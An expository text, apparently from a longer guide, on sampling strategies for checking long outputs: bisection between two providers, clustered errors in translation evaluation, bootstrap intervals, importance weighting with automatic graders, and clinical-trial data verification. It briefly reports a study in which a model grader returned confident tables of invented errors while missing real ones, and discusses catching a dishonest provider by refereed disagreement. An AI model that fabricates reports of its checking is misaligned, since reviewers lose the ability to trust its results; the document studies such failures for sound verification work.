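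Here the search works even if a spoiled prefix does not stay spoiled. A dishonest provider might disagree with the honest one, agree again and then disagree once more, and the search could end at any point where a disagreement begins. Any such point is enough to identify the dishonest provider, because the honest provider is right both before and after it. The referee therefore does not need to know which false step came first.

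The method requires one provider to be honest, since two providers who return the same wrong result never disagree. Each step must also have exactly one correct outcome. An agent's steps do not meet this requirement. Two sound runs of the same task will word their notes differently and consult different pages, so a difference between them is not evidence of an error. Debate between AI systems applies a similar idea to arguments whose steps no referee can compute.

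### Choosing between the two

Bisection locates a failure that the engineer already knows about. If she doesn't know whether the output is wrong, random sampling is the better fit, because she has no reason to look in one half of the record instead of the other. If the total after step 512 is right, the fault may lie later or may not exist. If she can test the final state, she should do that first, because it takes one check and bears on the whole record.

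Many outputs have no such test, so she still has to look for errors by random sampling. If a sampled step, say step 700, is faulty and the state there is wrong, she has the known failure that bisection needs and can search steps 1 to 700 in at most ten checks. She should do this because the error at step 700 may have come from an earlier step.

Once a reviewer knows that a run failed, her method should depend on how much work it takes to check a prefix. If one query can show whether the prefix contains an error, and errors tend to persist, she should bisect and then recheck the states just before and after the step she finds. If she would have to read the prefix to check it, it is better to start with the steps around a model's best guess and, if the error is not there, read from the beginning.

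## Clustered errors in long translations judged from sampled segments

The engineer's 20 random steps come from all over her record. People who check text usually read a passage or a whole document instead, because a sentence is hard to judge on its own. Errors in neighbouring sentences often have a common cause, which affects both how well a sample estimates the error rate and how likely it is to catch an error. Machine translation is a good field for studying this effect because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared systems every year since 2006, with people rating a sample of the output.

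The raters work on *segments*, usually one sentence each, grouped into documents such as news articles. In the method that *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted for WMT data, professional translators mark every error. A major error adds five points, most minor errors add one, and a hopelessly garbled segment adds 25, so lower scores are better. This takes a lot of work. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that 36 teams entered, but the budget typically covered human ratings of only 18 systems per language pair. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors for 2026. Researchers who can't afford to rate everything often sample whole documents. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) describes randomly sampling documents within each subject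 area, which reduced the translations per system from about 2,000 to about 450.

Segments of a document are alike because they share a subject, author and vocabulary. A system that mistranslates a technical term in the first paragraph will probably do so again in the fifth. Freitag and colleagues found that all the English–German systems had trouble with the same subset of documents, which suggests that the source text matters as well as the system. The quality of the human translations varied little between documents.

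### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Suppose the score of a segment is the overall average, plus an amount that all segments of its document share, plus an amount of its own. Write $\sigma_d^2$ for the variance of the shared part and $\sigma_e^2$ for the variance of the rest. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance $\sigma^2$ that lies between documents:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

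$r$ is also the correlation between two segments of the same document. When $r$ is 0, one segment's score doesn't help predict the other's, and when $r$ is 1, all segments of a document have the same score, so reading a second one adds no information.

Now a reviewer reads $m$ segments from one document and averages their scores. The variance of the sum contains $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ each and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $m^2$ gives

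$$\text{Var}(\text{document average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\,r\bigr].$$

Averaging over $D$ independently drawn documents divides this variance by $D$. Without clustering, $Dm$ segments would give a variance of $\sigma^2/(Dm)$, so clustering inflates the variance by the factor in brackets, which statisticians call the *design effect*.

With 10 documents of 20 segments and $r = 0.2$, the design effect is $1 + 19\cdot 0.2 = 4.8$. The 200 segments carry as much information as $200/4.8 \approx 42$ independent ones, and the margin of error is 2.2 times what a calculation that treats the segments as independent gives. The table shows the same effort spread over more documents.

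| Documents | Segments read in each | Design effect | Worth this many independent segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 4.8 | 42 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.8 | 71 |
| 40 | 5 | 1.8 | 111 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 |

Reading more of the same ten documents soon adds little. However long the documents are, they can never provide more information than $D/r = 50$ independent segments.

This calculation applies if the reviewer wants to know how well the system translates documents of this kind. If she cares only about the ten documents in front of her and has read them in full, she has no sampling error. If she cares only about a fixed test set but reads just a sample of it, she can draw a few segments from every document in proportion to its length. Differences between documents then no longer add to the error, so the similarity of segments within a document helps her, and the variance falls to roughly $(1-r)\sigma^2/n$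 for $n$ segments. With $r = 0.2$, 200 segments sampled this way give about the same precision as 250 drawn at random from the whole set.

### One passage or 20 scattered steps

Clustering also lowers the chance of catching an error when the sample is one continuous passage. Suppose the five faulty steps in the engineer's 200-step record are adjacent because one misunderstanding caused them all. If she checks 20 steps drawn individually at random, she still has a 41% chance of catching at least one error. If she instead picks a random passage of 20 consecutive steps, there are 181 possible passages. Unless the errors are near either end of the record, 24 of those passages include at least one error, so her chance is $24/181$, or about 13%.

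The general rule comes from counting starting places. A group of $c$ adjacent steps touches a run of $w$ adjacent errors from $c+w-1$ places out of roughly $N$, and a budget of $b$ steps pays for $b/c$ groups. The average number of groups that touch the run is therefore about

$$\frac{b}{N}\left(1+\frac{w-1}{c}\right).$$

For a run of more than one error, smaller groups are better.

| How the engineer arranges 20 checks | Chance of catching a run of five errors |
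|---|---|
| 20 single steps | 41% |
| 10 pairs | 27% |
| 5 groups of four | 19% |
| 1 passage of 20 | 13% |

In every row, the reviewer finds about half an error on average. The passage usually contains no errors, but when it overlaps the run, it contains about four of the five errors. Checking a passage is therefore a poor way to find out whether there is an error, though it shows her how far the errors extend.

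The argument for sampling passages is that readers of scattered units lose the context. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a claim that "the film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film. Some translation errors, such as a wrong pronoun or an inconsistent term, can be seen only by comparing sentences. Freitag and colleagues therefore gave their raters whole documents. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes splitting long documents into shorter ones but keeping at least two segments together, so that raters still have some context.

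The effect of losing context depends on how much it lowers the checker's sensitivity. If the engineer recognises every error when she reads steps together in a passage, scattered steps still catch the run of five more often unless her sensitivity without context is below about 28%. But a single error is equally likely to be sampled either way, so any loss of sensitivity makes scattered steps proportionally less likely to catch it. Scattered steps also seldom expose a contradiction between two of them. Checking short groups of consecutive steps is a reasonable compromise, similar to the one the translation studies reached.

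### Spreading ratings over documents

Freitag and colleagues simulated rating projects from their own data on ten systems, some of them human translators, in each of two language pairs. With a fixed total of 900 ratings per system, the system scores were most accurate when raters judged only three consecutive sentences per document and covered more documents. That would take 300 documents, but the English–German test set has only 130. Freitag and colleagues estimated that closely matching the ranking from all the data (a rank correlation of 0.9) would take 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

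Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, tested stratified sampling on the same ratings. They used a sample of 5% to 50% of the segments one rater had judged to predict the average score that rater gave to one system. They ran 54 such simulations per language pair, with 100 random draws at each sample size. The table gives the average prediction error in points.

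| How the segments were chosen | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole set | 0.171 | 0.290 |
| From each document in proportion to its length | 0.158 | 0.250 |
| More from documents where an automatic score predicted varied quality | 0.213 | 0.356 |
| The same, but judging variety from the ratings so far | 0.231 | 0.418 |

Proportional sampling reduced the error by 8% for English–German and 14% for Chinese–English. If this improvement came entirely from removing the differences between documents, the formula $(1-r)\sigma^2/n$ implies intraclass correlations of about 0.15 and 0.26, respectively. These estimates are rough because the smallest samples had fewer segments than there were documents, but they suggest that the 0.2 in the example is realistic.

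The more ambitious schemes did worse than random sampling. In theory, a reviewer should read more where quality varies more, but she has to guess where that is, and a wrong guess loses more than the refinement gains. Saldías and colleagues recommend proportional sampling, which in theory is never worse than random sampling on average. Correcting the result with an automatic score brought the total gain to 14% and 23%. But any single sample can still be unrepresentative, and the errors varied so much that Saldías and colleagues do not think their methods can reliably reduce the number of ratings needed. They advise using the methods to get a better estimate from a fixed number of ratings.

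Raters are a second source of clustering. If one person judges a whole document, all its scores share that person's severity. Average scores ranged from 3.50 to 6.27 among Freitag and colleagues' six Chinese–English raters. Saldías and colleagues found that they could predict a rater's average better from a sample of less than 10% of that rater's judgements than from the complete judgements of two other raters.

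Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied how to assign documents to raters so that repeating an evaluation would rank the translation systems the same way. They used translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three professional ratings of each translation, and simulated many smaller studies from these ratings. They measured stability as the chance that every significant difference found in one study would point the same way in another.

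Giving all translations of a document to the same rater improved stability most. For English–German it roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations freely, because a severe rater then penalises every system equally. For a fixed number of ratings, one rating on each of $n$ documents was consistently more stable than two ratings on each of $n/2$. This fits the design effect, since a second rating of a document adds no new document. Equal workloads for all raters worked better for English–German, but very unequal workloads worked better for English–Chinese, which Riley and colleagues attribute to differences between raters in judging individual documents. All their raters were experts, and they studied only rankings, so a second rating may be worth more with untrained raters or when measuring one system's quality.

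More recent work tries to improve on choosing documents at random. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, used WMT ratings for nine language pairs to test how well a subset reproduces the system ranking from the full test set. On their accuracy measure, random whole documents scored 87.2%, while random segments balanced across subject areas scored 91.3%. These figures come from separate experiments, but a gap in this direction is what we would expect if errors cluster within documents. Choosing the documents on which the systems' translations differ most raised the 87.2% to 89.6%. Choosing individual segments in a similar way matched random selection with only 77% of the data.

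A subset chosen this way is good for ranking systems but bad for estimating an error rate. Segments on which systems disagree are probably harder than average, so counting errors in them would overestimate how often the systems err. They may also take longer to rate, so a budget counted in segments can be misleading. Zouhar and colleagues cite a campaign in which three-word items took less than ten seconds and some longer ones took over three minutes.

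### Where errors gather in the text of language models

Errors in translations cluster partly because translations follow a source text. For text that a language model composes more freely, the evidence for clustering varies by task.

Errors seem to gather late in long summaries. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise long documents, divided each summary into five equal parts, and used a program to score how well the source supported each fact. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, summarising Wikipedia text of about 8,000 tokens, the scores were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. If these were shares of supported facts, a reader who checked only the first fifth would estimate that 24% were unsupported, when the figure for the whole summary was 30%. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the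 middle and recovered at the end, so summarising does not by itself produce the pattern. One of the four models, Mistral 7B, often scored lowest at the start, so a reader can't assume that the end is always weakest.

For stories, by contrast, *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that the number of contradictions grows roughly in proportion to length for a range of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the rate of contradictions rose steadily through the text, the number would grow faster than length. The comparison used only three broad length categories, so it could miss a modest rise in the rate.

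In biographies, one error hardly raises the chance of others. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 183 people and marked each fact as supported or not, using an automatic checker that agreed with human judges 89% of the time. The correlation in status between adjacent facts was about 0.1, and between facts farther apart it was close to zero. They also made the first sentence false and let the model continue. In the second sentence, 91.5% of facts were correct, compared with 92.0% after the original opening, and over all later sentences the share was slightly higher after the false opening.

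A correlation of 0.1 between neighbours has little effect on sampling. The design effect for 20 adjacent facts would be about 1.19, so they would give about as much information as 17 scattered ones. But the measured correlation could be too low, because the checker's mistakes blur any real pattern and the calculation subtracts each biography's own average. If the model gets a third of the facts wrong about an obscure poet and almost none about a film star, subtracting the averages removes that difference, which is the kind of clustering that the intraclass correlation measures.

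Zhao and colleagues found that errors are more frequent where the model has to write at length about one subject. When asked for 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 on their career, GPT-4o got 86.0% of facts right. When asked for 200 words on each in one text, it got 88.3% right. They suggest that the model uses its reliable knowledge first, then fills the remaining space with less certain details. A reviewer could therefore treat the sections of a report as strata and expect more errors in sections that are long relative to what is publicly known about their subjects.

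In some tasks, earlier errors do make later ones more likely. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, gave more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, tasks with a single correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices or writing out the complement of a DNA sequence. Models were more accurate early in an answer than late. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. A hard problem could cause both the earlier and the later errors, so they also edited the DNA answers, corrupting correct letters or fixing wrong ones, and had the model write the next letter again. Corrupting letters reduced accuracy more than fixing them improved it, and the correctness of the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the correctness of the last ten letters.

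Amit and colleagues edited a share of all the text written so far, while Zhao and colleagues falsified one sentence. The tasks also differ. A person's date of birth has little bearing on the prizes they won, but a model copying a sequence has to track its position. Scoring adds to the clustering because Amit and colleagues compared answers with the key position by position, so a model that skips one letter is marked wrong on most of what follows. They report that aligning answers with the key more leniently changes the results for some tasks.

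If errors spread in this way, an output tends to be either almost entirely correct or badly wrong. A few scattered checks, some near the end, then provide a good deal of information about that output, as in the earlier example of briefs from clean and badly scanned sources. They provide correspondingly less information about other outputs by the same model.

### Resampling whole documents

A reviewer who reports an error rate should give an interval that allows for clustering, which she can do without estimating $r$. Suppose she reads 20 segments in each of ten documents and finds 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 faulty ones, a total of 20 out of 200, or 10%. Treating the segments as independent gives a 95% interval from 5.8% to 14.2%.

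The *bootstrap* gives a better interval. She draws ten documents at random from her ten, with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all. She computes the error rate across all the segments in the drawn documents, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results runs from about 3% to 18.5%, an interval almost twice as wide as the naive one. Resampling single segments would reproduce the naive interval, because it breaks up the documents and so removes the clustering. Riley and colleagues also keep documents whole when they test whether two systems differ, swapping the labels of all of a document's segments together.

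With only ten documents, the bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow. A more cautious method treats the ten document rates as ten observations and uses the $t$ distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which gives 0.5% to 19.5%. Intervals that assume nothing about the distribution of scores are safer still, but Saldías and colleagues found two standard ones too wide to be useful for translation ratings. They were about ten times as wide as the typical error, because segment scores can range from 0 to 25 but most are close to 0.

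A reviewer who has only one long report cannot resample documents, but she can resample the report's sections if she has read parts of many of them and errors in different sections are roughly independent. If she has read only one continuous passage, she has a sample of one and cannot calculate how much the rest of the report differs from it.

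## Choosing what a person checks with an automatic grader

An *automatic grader* is a program, usually a language model, that gives each unit of an output a score, such as its probability of being wrong. Language models can now score every unit of a long output cheaply, even when a person has time to check only a few. Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues at Microsoft call tools that help a person check AI output in this way "co-audit" tools in *Co-audit* (2023). The scores can determine which units the person checks, and they can also supply a rough estimate that the person's checks then correct.

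As the engineer's case showed, reading only the steps that look suspicious gives no information about the others. A reviewer can avoid this by sampling suspicious units more often than the others, but not exclusively, and then correcting for the unequal sampling rates.

### Weighting the checks

Suppose the editor at the digital library receives a report of 1,000 claims, and a grader flags 100 of them as doubtful. Half of the flagged claims are wrong, and so are 5% of the other 900. That makes 50 + 45 = 95 errors, or 9.5%, but the editor doesn't know this. She has time for 120 checks and checks 60 randomly chosen claims from each group.

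On average she finds 30 errors among the flagged claims and three among the others. Dividing these 33 errors by the 120 claims she checked gives an error rate of 27.5%, almost three times the true figure, because each flagged claim was nine times as likely to be checked as each of the others.

*Importance weighting* corrects for this. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that claim $i$ enters the sample $S$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 if it is right. The *inverse-probability estimate* of the error rate is

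$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Each flagged claim has a 60/100 chance of being checked, so each error found among them counts as 1.67 errors. Each of the other claims has a 60/900 chance, so each error found among those counts as 15. The editor found 30 errors in flagged claims and 3 in the others, which gives an estimate of $30\cdot 1.67 + 3\cdot 15 = 95$, the correct total.

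The estimate is right on average because claim $i$ contributes $y_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, which averages to $y_i$. This holds even if the grader is poor, as long as every claim has some chance of selection. A claim with $\pi_i = 0$ contributes nothing whether it is right or wrong. If the editor read only the 100 flagged claims, she would put the error rate at 5% and miss the other 45 errors. A very small chance of selection makes the estimate unstable. If she read only nine of the 900 unflagged claims, each error she found there would count as 100 and raise her estimate by ten percentage points.

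### Finding errors and estimating their rate

The best way to divide the 120 checks depends on what the editor wants. The table gives the average number of errors she finds and the standard error of her estimate, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

| Flagged claims checked | Other claims checked | Errors found | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 51 | 4.3 |
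| 60 | 60 | 33 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 96 | 17 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 108 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Plain random sample of 120 | | 11 | 2.5 |

To correct as many errors as possible, a checker should read every claim the grader flagged. To estimate the error rate, she should mostly check claims the grader passed, where she will usually find nothing wrong. The even split between flagged and passed claims finds three times as many errors as a plain random sample and estimates the rate equally well, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who wants both.

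The split of 24 and 96 has the smallest standard error. To see why, let group $h$ make up a share $W_h$ of the report, let $S_h$ be the standard deviation of $y$ within it, and let $n_h$ be the number of checks it gets. Ignoring a small correction for drawing without replacement, the variance of the estimate is

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}.$$

Moving checks between groups stops helping when $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$ is the same in every group, so $n_h$ must be proportional to $W_hS_h$. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. For a group with error rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 for the flagged claims and 0.218 for the others. The products are $0.1\cdot 0.5 = 0.05$ and $0.9\cdot 0.218 = 0.196$, and dividing 120 checks in that ratio gives 24 to the flagged claims and 96 to the others. The flagged claims get fewer checks, despite their higher standard deviation,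 because they are only a tenth of all claims.

The improvement over a proportional split (12 and 108) is small. Most of the gain in precision comes from grouping the claims by the grader's score and fixing how many to check in each group, so the sample can't contain too many or too few flagged claims by chance.

### Selection by size

Financial auditors have long drawn samples with unequal probabilities, using each item's recorded value instead of a grader's score. In *monetary-unit sampling*, the auditor selects individual dollars and examines the invoices that contain them. Suppose a company's invoices add up to \$1,200,000 and the auditor wants 120 selections, so the interval between selections is \$10,000. She picks a random dollar within the first \$10,000 and takes every 10,000th dollar after it. An invoice for \$4,000 has a 40% chance of selection, and any invoice for \$10,000 or more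 is certain to be selected.

If the \$4,000 invoice should have been for \$3,000, the \$1,000 overstatement adds $1{,}000/0.4 = 2{,}500$ dollars to the inverse-probability estimate. Auditors usually get this figure by multiplying the overstated share of the invoice, 25%, by the sampling interval. If the sample has no overstatements, then by the rule of three the total overstatement is at most about 3/120 of the total, or \$30,000, at 95% confidence.

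The method is good at finding large overstatements. An invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded value, so large overstatements are in invoices that the auditor is likely to select. The method is poor at finding understatements. An invoice recorded at \$100 that should have been \$50,000 has a 1% chance of selection, and an invoice missing from the books has none. To look for missing bills, auditors have to sample from something else, such as payments the company made after the end of the year.

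The engineer could use the same method on her agent's log, selecting steps in proportion to the number of customer records each one changed. She would then be most likely to check the steps where a wrong change could do the most damage. This method would never select a step that should have changed 50,000 records but changed none, so she would also need to draw some steps with equal probability.

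### Correcting the grader's average

The editor could also average the grader's scores over all 1,000 claims and use her checks to correct the average. If $f_i$ is the grader's score for claim $i$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i-f_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The first term is the average grader score, and the second is a weighted sum of the differences between the person's verdicts and the grader's. Suppose a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, so the average score is 10%. With the even split, the editor finds that 30 flagged claims are right, which subtracts $30\cdot 1.67 = 50$ errors, and that three unflagged claims are wrong, which adds $3\cdot 15 = 45$. The correction is $-5/1{,}000$, or minus half a percentage point, and the estimate is 9.5%.

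This is the same result as before, because all claims within a group have the same score and the editor already sampled the two groups separately. If she instead draws a plain random sample of 120, the correction changes the estimate but can make it less precise. With these scores, the standard error rises from 2.5 to 2.6 points, because a score of 1 is too high for claims that are right half the time. Multiplying the scores by 0.45, the difference between the two groups' error rates, lowers it to 2.2 points. A proportional split gives the same precision without the correction.

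*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the correction into a general method. It gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the algorithm that makes the predictions, and better predictions give narrower intervals. A later version, PPI++, estimates the best multiplier for the grader's scores from the data. In large samples, its intervals are no wider than those from human checks alone, because it can ignore the grader by setting the multiplier to zero.

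### How many checks this saves

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply the correction separately within groups. A grader may be reliable on whether an answer names the capital of France but not on whether it gives good advice about cooking a hamburger, so giving its scores the same weight on both questions wastes information. They divided the items into ten groups by the grader's score and tested the method on summaries, on answers with a supporting document, and on photographs of galaxies. At best, PPI++ without groups made the confidence intervals about 10%, 20% and 25% narrower on these three tasks, respectively, than human ratings alone. Grouping raised these figures to about 20%, 30% and 35%.

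Fisch and colleagues also report that, for the summaries, 300 human ratings with their method gave about the same precision as 600 without it. Matching 600 ratings would require an interval 29% narrower, while a 20% reduction makes 300 ratings worth about 470. Both figures are approximate readings from plots, so it is fairer to say that the method saves a third to a half of the human ratings. The intervals are guaranteed to be valid only for large samples.

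Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, choose individual units instead of groups. They show that the variance of the corrected estimate is smallest when $\pi_i$, the probability of checking unit $i$, is proportional to the typical size of the grader's error on that unit. These errors aren't known beforehand, so the method estimates them from the model's uncertainty or from a second model trained to predict them. If the estimated error is close to zero but the real one is large, dividing by a tiny $\pi_i$ makes the estimate very unstable. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix these probabilities with equal ones for all units, which also guarantees that every unit has some chance of selection.

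The table shows the share of human labels they saved at equal precision.

| Quantity estimated | Saved against random sampling without a model | Saved against random sampling with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income in California | about 80% | over 60% |
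| Relationship between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

None of these quantities is an error rate in text written by a language model. For the surveys, the researchers also trained the predictor on half of the data, which is far more than an editor would have for a new kind of report. When they trained it on only ten examples, choosing units by the predictor's uncertainty could be worse than choosing them at random. Retraining it on the labels as they came in removed this problem.

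One rule for yes-or-no questions makes the probability of checking a unit proportional to the chance that the predicted answer is wrong. In the editor's report, even if the grader's probabilities were perfectly accurate (50% for flagged claims and 5% for others), this rule would make a flagged claim ten times as likely to be checked as an unflagged one. Her 120 checks would split into about 63 flagged claims and 57 others, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from a plain random sample. The best split makes a flagged claim only a little over twice as likely to be checked. Averaging the rule's probabilities with equal probabilities gives about 38 flagged claims and 82 others, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

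### Recent tests on language models

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) also accounts for the grader's cost, dividing one budget between cheap automatic ratings and expensive human ones. The method's savings were largest when some examples were much harder than others.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more elaborate methods justify the extra effort. They used data in which people had already judged every item: three sets of preferences between AI responses, and the answers of 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions. For each method, they hid the judgements, revealed only those the method selected, up to a quarter of the items, and compared the resulting estimate with the result from all the judgements.

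Their baseline was the proportional split, with items divided into ten groups by grader score. On the preference data, sampling without regard to the scores gave a mean squared error 1.07 to 1.62 times as large, and for one question-answering system it was 2.7 times as large. Shuffling the scores among the items removed the advantage of grouping, so that advantage came from the grader. Correcting the estimate as well reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, even with the best possible multipliers, which nobody could know in advance. Grouping had already used most of the information in the scores, as the editor's example shows.

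Sending more checks to the groups where the grader was less certain reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by half in the best case, but raised it by 72% in the worst. For that system, the grader was almost certain that the answers in its top group were supported by the cited evidence, so the method cut the checks there from 25 to five. But people accepted only 77% of those answers. Making the grader's probabilities less extreme reduced the error in 20 of 27 cases, and making them more extreme increased it in 26.

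The methods that choose individual items did no better. A recent variant of Zrnic and Candès's method, which also uses a small pilot sample, beat the same method with equal selection probabilities for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the simple baseline for only four. It also went over its budget of 250 checks in about 48% of runs, because it limits only the average number of checks.

The uncertainty-based split lowered the estimation error for most systems, but it picked the best of the 19 less often than the proportional split did (97.2% of runs compared with 99.1%). Its confidence intervals could also be too narrow. With 100 checks per system, the 95% intervals for the system with the overconfident grader contained the true value only 85.5% of the time.

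Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a proportional sample from five to ten groups and taking a weighted average of the human verdicts. Saldías and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about translation. A reviewer with old judgements of similar outputs can use them to test whether a more elaborate method would help. Liu and colleagues found no reliable way to tell from the scores alone. Their advice concerns estimation, so an editor who mainly wants to find and correct errors still has good reason to read the flagged claims first.

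### Errors that the grader shares with the author

A grader can make the search for a critical error worse if it tends to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the report. Suppose the editor's report contains one critical error. With the even split, she has a 60% chance of checking that claim if the grader flagged it and 6.7% if it did not, compared with 12% for a plain random sample. If the grader flags the critical error with probability $h$, her overall chance is

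$$0.6\,h + 0.067\,(1-h),$$

which exceeds 12% when $h$ is above 10%. That is the share of all claims that the grader flags. The grader therefore helps if it is more likely to flag the critical error than an ordinary claim. This is a low bar for most errors, but a false claim that one model produced confidently may get an equally confident pass from a similar one.

Graders share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate, and between models with the same developer or architecture. This is awkward for an editor, who would want the most accurate grader available. He and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1 was worse at reviewing its own records is consistent with these results.

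Adding more graders helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the errors of ten language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The design effect for clustered segments gives the same number: $10/(1+9\cdot 0.21) \approx 3.5$. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, the difference between two systems was statistically significant only if the analysis ignored this correlation.

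A different kind of grader may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of automatic judge. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and combining the two types in sequence gained little. The paper does not establish the cause. The models' shared training may be responsible, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

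Shared errors do not bias the weighted estimate, since its validity does not depend on the grader. They can still mislead an editor with a small sample. Suppose only 1% of the 900 unflagged claims are wrong, so the true error rate is 5.9%. If she checks 60 of the unflagged claims, she has a 54% chance of finding none of the nine errors. If she finds none there and the expected 30 among the flagged claims, her estimate is 5.0%. The usual formula then gives an interval from 4.2% to 5.8%, which excludes the true rate, because it treats the unflagged claims as if they had no errors. She should use the rule of three for those claims, which allows up to 5% of them, or 45, to be wrong.

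### Graders on long inputs

A grader given too much text may stop reporting what is in it. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "improvements" changed to "deteriorations") and an absurd phrase. They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

| How the model received the papers | Planted errors | Found |
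|---|---|---|
| One at a time (2 papers) | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| In batches of three and seven | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| In six batches of eight | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

On the six batches of eight, the model returned complete tables, with page numbers and explanations, and no indication that it had failed. The tables listed phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" that were in none of the papers. An editor who used them to choose what to check would waste her time on invented errors and miss the real ones among the claims the model hadn't flagged.

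The study's design gives reason to doubt Parekh and colleagues' explanation that scale caused the collapse. The model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven papers, so one extra paper per batch is unlikely to explain a fall to 2.8%. They gave the model web addresses instead of the text, and note that it may have failed to open the files. They ran each test once, on the free version of a single model. The study is better evidence that a grader can fail without any sign of it than that it fails at a particular length.

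A program could have caught the invented errors by searching each paper for the quoted phrase, as Parekh and colleagues recommend, but not the errors the model missed. In the first two tests, the model found 75% of the absurd phrases but only half of the reversed claims, which are more like the errors a real report would contain. A planted error is useful for testing a grader only if it resembles the errors the author actually makes.

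The editor can use her checks of unflagged claims to estimate how many errors the grader misses. Three errors in 60 such checks give a 95% interval of about 1% to 14% for the error rate among unflagged claims, or nine to 125 errors among the 900. If 50 of the flagged claims are wrong, the grader could have caught anywhere from 29% to 85% of the report's errors. She would have to check many more unflagged claims to narrow this range, and most of them would be correct.

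## Partial source data verification in clinical trials

Medical researchers, like editors, have to decide how much to check. Many began by checking every value and have since tried to find out how much of that checking they can drop.

In a clinical trial, hospital staff treat patients according to a written plan, the *protocol*, and copy results from the patients' medical notes into the trial's database. *Source data verification* means comparing the values in the database with those notes. The trial's *sponsor*, the organisation responsible for it, sends a *monitor* to each hospital, or *site*, to do this. For example, she compares a patient's day 14 blood pressure in the database with the notes. If they differ, she raises a *query*, and the hospital staff correct or explain the value. She checks one data point at a time, and a large trial has hundreds of thousands of them.

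### Why sponsors checked everything

Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, date the custom of checking all the data to the 1990s. Several cases of fraud had made headlines, and in 1996 the ICH, a body through which drug regulators and industry agree on common rules, issued its E6 guideline on good clinical practice. E6 stated a general need for site visits, and many sponsors had their monitors check all the data. The guideline did not require this, since the same passage allowed sponsors to choose which values to check by statistical sampling. Checking everything was probably the easiest policy to defend to an inspector.

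It was also expensive. Mealer, Kittelson and colleagues (2013), in *Remote Source Document Verification in Two National Clinical Trials Networks*, cite estimates that verification takes 46% of a monitor's time on site and about 40% of the cost of a mid- or late-stage trial. Von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues (2017), in *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, cite a lower estimate of "up to 25%" of the budget.

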